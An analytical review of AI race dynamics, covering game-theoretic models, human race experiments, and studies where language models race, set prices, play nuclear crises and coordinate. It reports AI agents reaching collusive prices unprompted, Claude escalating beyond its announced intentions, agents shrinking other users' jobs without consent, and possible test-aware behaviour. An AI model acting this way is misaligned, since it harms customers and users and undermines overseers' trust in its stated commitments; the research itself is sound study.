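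Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. But in this model each company picks one research share and keeps it, so nobody can respond to a broken pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of such a response can sustain a slower pace. Gan's result is therefore a stronger argument against pledges that rivals can't check than against pledges in general.

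Open publication slows companies even without a speed limit. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also move all of them forward, so each would take into account the full hazard it added. They would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Delayed releases and private research would bring back part of the incentive to race. Foreign rivals could also use the findings, which is a serious drawback if followers rely on the leader's ideas as heavily as Gan assumes in his two-country model.

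In the model, safety audits reduce the chance of catastrophe much less without limits on speed, which the White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not set. If audits made every company raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the companies would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, the most they could then spend. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if a common rule also set the research share. If audits instead made safety research more productive, companies would race faster, which would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit.

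The model may understate the value of audits because it includes only their effect on safety work. An auditor who told rivals how fast a company was advancing would also shorten the lag that makes pacing hard to sustain. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so its audits may not have this effect.

### If the danger is smaller

Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and repeats the analysis with 25 percent, adjusting the model so that companies still choose to spend 50 percent on research.

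| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Research share without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Research share without the externality | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Cut in cumulative hazard that a racing company wants for a month's delay | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| Contest's share of the extra risk, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
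| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Contest's share, average | 65% | 44% |

In the less dangerous case, a common rule still lowers the chance of catastrophe, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The main cause of the extra risk also changes, on average, from the contest at 75 percent to the externality at 25 percent. A policy that only made winning less valuable would therefore do less good if AI turned out to be less dangerous than the main example assumes.

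If the risk in a full-speed race is below about 12 percent, impatience and the externality are enough to push companies past the 50 percent research share that Gan assumes for a race, even with no prize for speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates. If the risk were that low, a common rule would still slow companies down, but removing the contest would not bring their research share below 50 percent.

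## Race experiments with human players

Models of AI races predict behavior by assuming that players understand their payoffs or copy whoever is doing well. Experiments can show how people behave when some of them misjudge the risks or have odd reasons for their choices. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the closest match to the models, an online experiment in which pairs of volunteers played two companies racing for "technological supremacy". The instructions didn't mention AI.

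### The rules, and one short race

In each round of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe development moves it 1.5 steps. Each player also earns points in every round (A's come first):

| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
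| A chooses Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A chooses Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earns a player 1.4 points more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds, and it has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. It lasts nine rounds on average, and nobody knows which round will be the last.

The company that has gone further wins 100 points. If they tie, each gets 50. The winner then risks a setback that wipes out all its points from the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the players' group. Tied players both face this risk. The loser doesn't, and keeps the points it earned in each round.

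Here is a five-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent:

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) | Total steps (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 1.5, 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 5.5, 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 6.5, 6 |

A wins by half a step and has 108.4 points, including the prize. It chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so it has a 36 percent chance of a setback and an expected score of 69.4 points. B keeps 6.6 points. If B had chosen Unsafe in the last round, the companies would have tied, each with an expected score of about 37 points. That would have raised B's expected score by about 30 points, but B couldn't have known the race was about to end.

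To see what the maximum risk does to the incentives, suppose each player has to pick one kind of development and stick to it. A player's expected points are then:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the race is a trust dilemma. A player should choose Safe at 60 percent only if it is at least 68 percent sure that its rival will too, but at 90 percent, being 3 percent sure is enough.

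Real players can switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, which makes a small amount of Unsafe development attractive even at the highest risk. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player in a five-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe can raise their expected points from 55 to about 87 by choosing Unsafe once, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize.

### More risk, but no more caution

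Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected players' general taste for risk, which they measured by having each player pick one of six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels. A winner who played Unsafe that often at the 90 percent level had about an even chance of losing everything. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that an evolutionary model of the same game predicts a drop in Unsafe play from 98 percent of moves at the 60 percent level to 2 percent at the 90 percent level. Models of this kind can be right about the direction of an incentive's effect and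 still badly overestimate its size.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, after noticing that players weren't behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, and the differences from the other two groups were barely statistically significant. (A figure caption in the paper gives the direction of this effect backwards.) But the groups played in different months and drew on different populations. South Africans made up 69 percent of players in the 10 percent group and only 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The maximum risk has no significant effect in regressions that account for nationality, other traits, and the influence of paired players on each other.

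Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

### Copying a rival

After the data supported neither hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes than preregistered results are, and these came from observing players' choices rather than from randomly varying a rival's moves.

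Players tended to do what their rival had just done, and this was the clearest pattern. In a regression that also accounts for race position and the player's earlier choices, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.3, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70 percent of the time. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) Pham and colleagues, who reanalyzed the data to compare people with language models in the same race, also found that the rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's next one.

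The size of the effect is less certain. The preregistered type of regression allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others. In that regression, for a player who has just chosen Safe in a level race, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe are 1.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, a result just short of statistical significance. The comparable figure in the main regressions is 1.8. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

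First-round choices also predict later ones, though weakly. Players who started with Unsafe had 34 percent higher odds of choosing it later. Once the regression includes race position and both players' last moves, that figure drops to about 24 percent and is no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is mixed. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raises the odds of an Unsafe move by 34 percent, which is barely significant. But the regression lets the effect of race position depend on what both players did last, and adding up its coefficients gives a different answer for each case:

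| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Effect of being one step further behind on the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | × 1.34 |
| Safe | Unsafe | × 1.08 |
| Unsafe | Safe | × 0.84 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | × 0.81 |

After choosing Unsafe, players were more cautious when they were behind. These cases are the majority because players chose Unsafe more often than Safe. A simpler regression that averages over all four cases finds no significant effect of position, and its estimate is slightly in the direction of more Unsafe play by the player who is ahead.

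A player's position is also hard to separate from its habits. Each Unsafe move gains the same half step, so a player can be ahead only if it has chosen Unsafe more often than its rival. Pham and colleagues found that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, but this follows largely from the rules. When the researchers sorted the players into four rough types, only 5.6 percent belonged to the type named for catching up.

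Even if falling behind clearly affected players' choices, fear of losing might not be the reason. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player who is far behind and expects to stay there can collect the extra 1.4 points a round without risk. A real developer that is losing a race has no such protection if its unsafe system causes an accident.

### Leaders and laggards in earlier experiments

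Economists have run laboratory races for much longer, usually modelled on patent races. Players invest in research, and the first to reach a target wins a prize. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a well-known model of such races and found only limited support for it. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and a widening gap didn't turn the race into a near-monopoly. Tied players invested more near the finish, as the model predicts, but players in general invested more as they progressed.

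In later experiments, players who fell behind tended to make less effort. *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) found that one player usually gained a lasting lead in races with no fixed end, and that investment was highest when rivals were close. Similarly, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that players made the most effort when tied, less when leading, and the least when behind.

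These results are compatible with the idea that laggards take more risks, because investing in a patent race costs money, while choosing Unsafe in the AI race game immediately pays more. A developer that falls behind could cut back its research, or continue it and spend less on safety. The patent races suggest that competition is most intense when rivals are level, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' argument that a small lead allows little caution.

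Leaders sometimes gamble too. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied contests in which players choose between a safe and a risky strategy. They found that risk-taking depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two sides' gambles tend to succeed or fail together, and their players mostly behaved as the theory predicted. For instance, if two AI developers are considering the same untested training method, the leader can protect its lead by copying the laggard's gamble, because the method will either work for both or fail for both. If the laggard is betting on something unrelated, the leader may do better to play safe, because its own gamble could fail while the laggard's succeeds. Developers who use similar methods may therefore have less reason to become cautious once they are ahead.

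### Two pounds and a private setback

The prize in Fernández Domingos and Han's race was worth £2, and an extra Unsafe move earned about 3 pence, not counting any effect on the prize. With a company's future or a country's security at stake, people might be more careful or might feel more pressure to win, and the experiment can't show which. Its players also decided alone, within two minutes, whereas boards and cabinets argue among themselves, take advice and answer to shareholders or voters.

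A reckless player in this game can ruin only themselves, which is a bigger limitation than the small prize. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would hold back to protect others, or test the situation in many race models, where a disaster destroys what both sides have. A version in which one player's setback also wiped out the rival's points would be more informative about AI and not much harder to run.

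On the other hand, the players had far better information than AI developers usually do. They could see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk, and cheating was impossible. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Perfect monitoring evidently isn't enough to restrain strangers who can't talk to each other, make an agreement or build a reputation that lasts beyond one race. Governments and companies can do all of these things, so the experiment doesn't show how well monitoring would work alongside an agreement.

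### Role-playing governments and companies

Players do talk to each other in Intelligence Rising, a facilitated role-play game in which teams play governments and AI companies while AI becomes more powerful. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version of the game after 30 events. The game was for people and organizations that already worked on AI strategy and policy or wanted to, so its players probably took the dangers of AI more seriously than the average executive or minister does.

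The game's three lead facilitators later drew lessons from sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024, with an independent party collecting their views. Their recollections can suggest patterns to study, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often groups raced or cooperated. Facilitators notice some games more than others, have opinions about AI policy, and help produce the outcomes they later describe. If a facilitator decides that a rushed system fails, racing looks dangerous in that session, whether or not it would be in reality. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* lists promoting "shared visions for beneficial AI" as one use of role-play. That is a reasonable aim for teaching, but it makes role-play less suitable for measuring how often people cooperate.

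Using real officials solves part of the problem, because they know how governments make decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. But their task was to handle a simulated crisis, so the exercises provide little evidence about whether the same officials would race against a rival state.

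War on the Rocks argues that a wargame, especially one played only once or twice, is valuable partly for showing how and why players reach their decisions. This is a better reason to use Intelligence Rising than any count of its outcomes. In one session with five players, the person playing China had played before and began putting large resources into secret moves early in the game. A model in which each side can only race or hold back, in full view of the other, doesn't allow that choice.

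## Experiments in which AI systems are the players

AI systems now make some of the choices that people made in the race experiments. A system counts as a competitor once its choices change what a rival thinks it best to do, even if a manager or minister could overrule it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer report in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites an Anthropic blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents, which may end up negotiating with each other. Payne notes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that defense ministries are exploring AI advice for crises. A leader with minutes to decide may have little time to question that advice.

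### Language models in the race game

Pham and colleagues had copies of the same model race each other in the two-player game, in which each company chooses Safe or Unsafe development every round. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with the records of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The figure was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

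The next table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe at each level of maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
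| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply to risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent, which is also the best policy for a player who must stick to one kind of development. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33 percent suggests that it mostly chose Safe at 60 percent too, where the evolutionary model of the game predicts far less caution. Opus 5 was racing a copy of itself, though, so this doesn't show that it would choose Safe against a Gemini model.

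People varied far more than any one model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the records by their sequence of moves, they found 11 common patterns. All 11 occurred among people, but three of them covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move was little help in predicting what the model did next. In a statistical model that used five facts about the race, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

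The larger races, with three to five players, used only the two GPT nano models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither showed the steady rise in Unsafe choices that several race models would predict as players are added. However, adding players also made the prompts longer and changed the payoffs. Two players who both choose Safe gain 1 point each per round, whereas five players who all choose Safe lose 0.2 points each. With ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, this is weak evidence about crowded races.

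### Learning that counts a rival's learning

These models played without any further training. Other experiments use agents that learn from repeated games, and in these an agent can try opponent shaping, which means counting the effect of its own behavior on what the other agent learns. The best-known early method is LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner changes its settings, θ₁, in whatever direction raises its own expected payoff, V₁, if the other player stays the same:

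θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

Here δ is the size of the step and ∇₁V₁ is the slope of the payoff as θ₁ changes. LOLA adds a second term to the step:

δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

In this term, ∇₂V₁ is how much player 1 gains when player 2's settings change, ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how much player 1's settings change the direction in which player 2 learns, and η is the size of player 2's learning step.

Suppose A and B play two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. For simplicity, A always defects in the first round and B always defects in the second. B cooperates in the first round with probability q. If it does, A rewards it by cooperating in the second round with probability r; otherwise A defects. A's expected total is 2 + 3q − rq, and B's is 2 − q + 3rq.

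Let r start at 0.2 and q at 0.5, with both step sizes at 0.1. A's step then has two parts:

- Rewarding B costs A something, so the slope of A's payoff as r rises is −q, or −0.5. The ordinary term is 0.1 × −0.5, or −0.05.
- A gains 3 − r, or 2.8, for each unit that q rises. The slope that B learns from is 3r − 1, which goes up by 3 for each unit that r rises. The added term is 0.1 × 0.1 × 2.8 × 3, or 0.084.

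An ordinary learner therefore cuts r to 0.15, while a LOLA learner raises it to 0.234. If B keeps learning in the ordinary way, four LOLA steps raise r to about 0.35. B does better by cooperating once r is above one third, so it starts learning to cooperate. In a single-round game the added term would be zero, because B gains 1 by defecting whatever A does.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times on a long repeated version of the game. Ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. Pairs of LOLA learners mostly cooperated by learning tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move. But LOLA assumes the other player is an ordinary learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself.

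*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) was the first study to test opponent shaping with language models, and found that they could influence each other's learning just by playing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that trained against varied opponents learned to adapt during a game, which an opponent could exploit to extort them. When two agents that had learned to extort trained against each other, they pushed each other toward cooperation. A developer that hopes to start a "race to the top" is also trying to shape its rivals, but it has to guess their payoffs and how quickly they learn. LOLA is either given this information or estimates it from many rounds of play.

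### High prices without an agreement

Fish and colleagues had language-model agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. In each period, each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, then set a price and wrote plans for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

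The main experiment used GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024. Prices settled above the competitive level, which is the level at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its own price. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the 1.92 that a monopolist owning both firms would charge. Profits were 22 percent above the competitive level.

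The agents seem to keep prices high partly because they fear retaliation. Their plans seldom mentioned price wars, but nearly all the mentions were warnings against them. When Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's plans with one of these warnings, the agent set substantially higher prices than it had without the change. Agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. The same kind of restraint could sustain pacing between AI developers, though in these experiments it means higher prices for customers. AI agents that are good at keeping a safety agreement without a court to enforce it may also be good at fixing prices.

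Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went. When the prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume, the average price was about 1.69, still 15 percent above the competitive level. When only one of the two agents had this prompt, it charged less than its rival and earned more. Another prompt told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In theory this should weaken the threat of later retaliation, but the average price hardly changed. The agents evidently don't calculate as the players in repeated-game models do, even when they reach a similar result. The market was much simpler than most real ones, with two sellers and no new competitors.

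### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games in total. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

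At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Three all-out nuclear attacks occurred. Gemini chose one, and accidents turned lesser actions by GPT-5.2 into the other two. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

According to deterrence theory, credible threats should make opponents cautious, but after nuclear threats and strikes, opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have backed down anyway. Two games in which a model played a copy of itself are more informative, because both sides in each were rated highly credible. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear stage on turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. With one game per pair, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea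 that credibility makes a rival safer only if the rival intends restraint.

Claude was least likely to do what it had announced when the stakes were high. At low levels of escalation, it did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. In the middle range, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Schelling suggested that parties who can't enforce an agreement should proceed in small steps. Claude's record shows a risk in then moving to large steps, because an agent that keeps its word when the stakes are low may not keep it when they are high.

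Against other models, GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. It won six of those eight games and lost all four games without one. This resembles the feared collapse of restraint near the end of an AI race. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

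### Groups of agents with something to share

Agents can also do badly when their users have every reason to compromise. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served a whole group (a coordinator) with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. They used up to five models in 77 scenarios. In three of the four settings, the two Claude models did as follows:

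| What the users shared | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for merging code | Share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

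In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and coordinators honored one user's particular request about twice as often as teams did.

The causes varied. In the computing-budget setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In the group bookings, someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request arrived before that agent ordered in only about half to two-thirds of cases.

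Simple fixes often worked. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate in the clinic from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, higher than its coordinator's rate. When a platform made agents read their messages before ordering, 73 percent of failed Opus 5 bookings succeeded on a second try, compared with 46 percent without the check. Much of the trouble was therefore poor organization. Developers in a race have a harder problem, because each may gain by racing even if it has read every message. But the same lapses could break a real agreement. If one company's agents start a training run because they haven't read that a rival has paused, the rival may think the company is cheating.

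Copies of a model can also hinder each other by making the same choice. In one test from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents finished all their jobs only if at least six chose one resource and at least two chose another. With one model, about 73 percent of choices went to the first resource, close to the ideal share, whether all agents in a group saw the same number in the prompt or each saw a different one. But different numbers led agents in the same group to choose differently, and nine of the 24 groups then finished all their jobs.

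### Prompts, tests and older models

The wording of a prompt can matter more than the game. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as highly willing to take risks instead of highly averse to them, models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. Among people, measured risk tolerance had almost no relation to how they played. Payne's scenarios also encouraged aggression. One included a statement that the model's opportunity might not come again, which Claude cited as a reason to press on. A figure such as 95 percent therefore describes the particular models and instructions tested. The sensitivity to wording is still useful to know about, because companies and governments will write prompts too and may not know which phrases make an agent more aggressive.

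Some models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues questioned Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They didn't give the seven main models this test, so a high rate of Unsafe play by one of them could reflect either a preference for speed or mistakes in calculating how a round changes the race.

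Another objection is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. A model could hardly mistake Payne's crisis between fictional superpowers for a real one. It might escalate more freely because nobody can die, or less freely if it expects developers to be watching, and the experiments can't show which. The objection is weaker for the pricing study, because its prompts closely resemble a real request from a shopkeeper.

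Models also change quickly, and none of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, which led the rankings in late November 2026. High prices persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and Payne sees parallels with an earlier prisoner's dilemma tournament, in which older OpenAI models were cooperative and older Gemini models ruthless. But GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, both from OpenAI, played the race very differently. New models seem more likely to share the general tendency to price above the competitive level than any one model's rate of escalation or Unsafe play.

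### From agents to firms and states

The experiments are direct evidence of what AI agents do when given a goal and allowed to act. That already matters to a firm that delegates pricing to AI agents, because they could reach collusive prices without any manager intending it. A government that uses AI only for advice can reject the advice, so Payne's results show what advice it might receive but not how often it would go to war.

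The models are much less reliable as stand-ins for human leaders. Payne suggests having them play thousands of simulated crises, provided that researchers first check where their judgment differs from that of humans. His own games had no human players, but he cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Running thousands of games would also make researchers too certain of the results if one model kept repeating a narrow set of strategies, as most models did in the race game.

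That narrowness would matter in real competition if rivals used the same model. Two firms using the same pricing agent might find it easier to keep prices high. Two governments using the same crisis adviser might both hold back, as the copies of GPT-5.2 did, or both escalate, as the copies of Claude did.

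## Comparison with nuclear deterrence and past arms races

Laboratory races and simulated crises leave out the fear for national survival that drives real arms races, so people who worry about AI often turn to nuclear history. Dario Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to Anthropic's staff, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, often cites the International Atomic Energy Agency when asked how to regulate AI. Both examples come from *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of an essay in the magazine of that name. The essay warns that the comparison overstates the success of nuclear arms control, which is still debated.

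### What rivals believed and what was true

Fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb helped start the American bomb program. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on it. Many scientists joined the American program, the Manhattan Project, believing that Germany was ahead. But the German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German researchers never got a reactor working. The Allies had also sabotaged the German effort, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out.

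Allied investigators found documents in late 1944 showing how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. By then the program had other purposes, and the United States used the bomb against Japan after Germany had surrendered. Proof that a rival isn't racing may therefore come too late to stop a program that began out of fear of that rival.

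The "missile gap" was also imaginary. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about mass-producing missiles. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs then helped show that the United States was ahead. By September 1961, the estimate of Soviet launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25.

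The United States continued its build-up even after better information corrected the mistake, and it eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. American officials also made their lead public, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. Many historians think he put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his weakness. This is a real example of the race models' prediction that a laggard may take bigger risks once everyone knows it is behind.

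Inspection had a better record, though it took decades to arrange. The United States wouldn't accept limits it couldn't check, and the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies. The agreements of 1972 avoided the problem by limiting missile launchers and missile defenses, which satellites could count. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on the military, accepted inspectors at Soviet missile sites under a treaty that banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons program after signing it.

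These cases are all famous, two of them because the fear turned out to be wrong, so they can't show how often such fears are justified. But governments in these cases made very large decisions based on poor estimates of what their rivals were doing, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI developers and governments to do better.

### Why waiting was safe in the Cold War

Nuclear deterrence eventually rested on mutual assured destruction (MAD). As Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, explain, a superpower that attacked the other could expect the victim to destroy it in a second strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts this into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of striking. If waiting is worth 0, striking first pays only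 when victory is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Suppose I is 8 and D is 200. If π is 0.8, victory must be worth more than 60 to justify an attack. If hidden missiles and submarines cut π to 0.1, the threshold rises to 1,880, and doubling D to 400 raises it to 3,680. More destructive weapons therefore made each side more willing to wait, as long as enough of them could survive an attack.

In the AGI race the paper describes, the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't make anyone more willing to wait, because the disaster would also harm the side that waits. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can be understood as an attempt to make waiting safe again, since a state that can stop its rival's project in time doesn't have to race against it.

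### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals could be destroyed too. Since rivals would be in danger whether the project succeeded or failed, they have a reason to stop it before it is finished.

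The threat is to disable a rival's AI project, first through covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that disabling a project is feasible because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to hide or bury. The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers.

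Each side is then supposed to hold back because it expects to lose its investment if it tries to dominate the other. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this to stay stable on its own. They want states to explain in advance how their responses would escalate, build data centers away from cities, and eventually allow inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to get through the years before states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

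Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates the claim that states will behave like this from the claim that they should, and breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months, and if it does, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. He presents the product, about 25 percent, as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But the first two steps already include that delay, so his figures imply a 42 percent chance. The 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down, which is closer to what deterrence is meant to achieve.

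### MAD and MAIM compared

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list the conditions that made MAD work and find that MAIM meets few of them. The table covers most of their points and adds a comparison of the number of actors.

| Condition | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch | Large data centers are visible, but new algorithms and a model's abilities mostly aren't |
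| Attribution | A missile's path usually shows who fired it | Sabotage can be anonymous, and AI agents may attack without orders |
| Clear red lines | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which developers approach by degrees |
| Survivable retaliation | Enough weapons survive a first strike to destroy the attacker | Not part of the design, since rivals act before the project is finished |
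| Number of actors | Mainly two superpowers | The United States, China and perhaps Russia, with many private developers |
| Time to react | Minutes of warning, but surviving forces can strike later | Estimates range from minutes to years |

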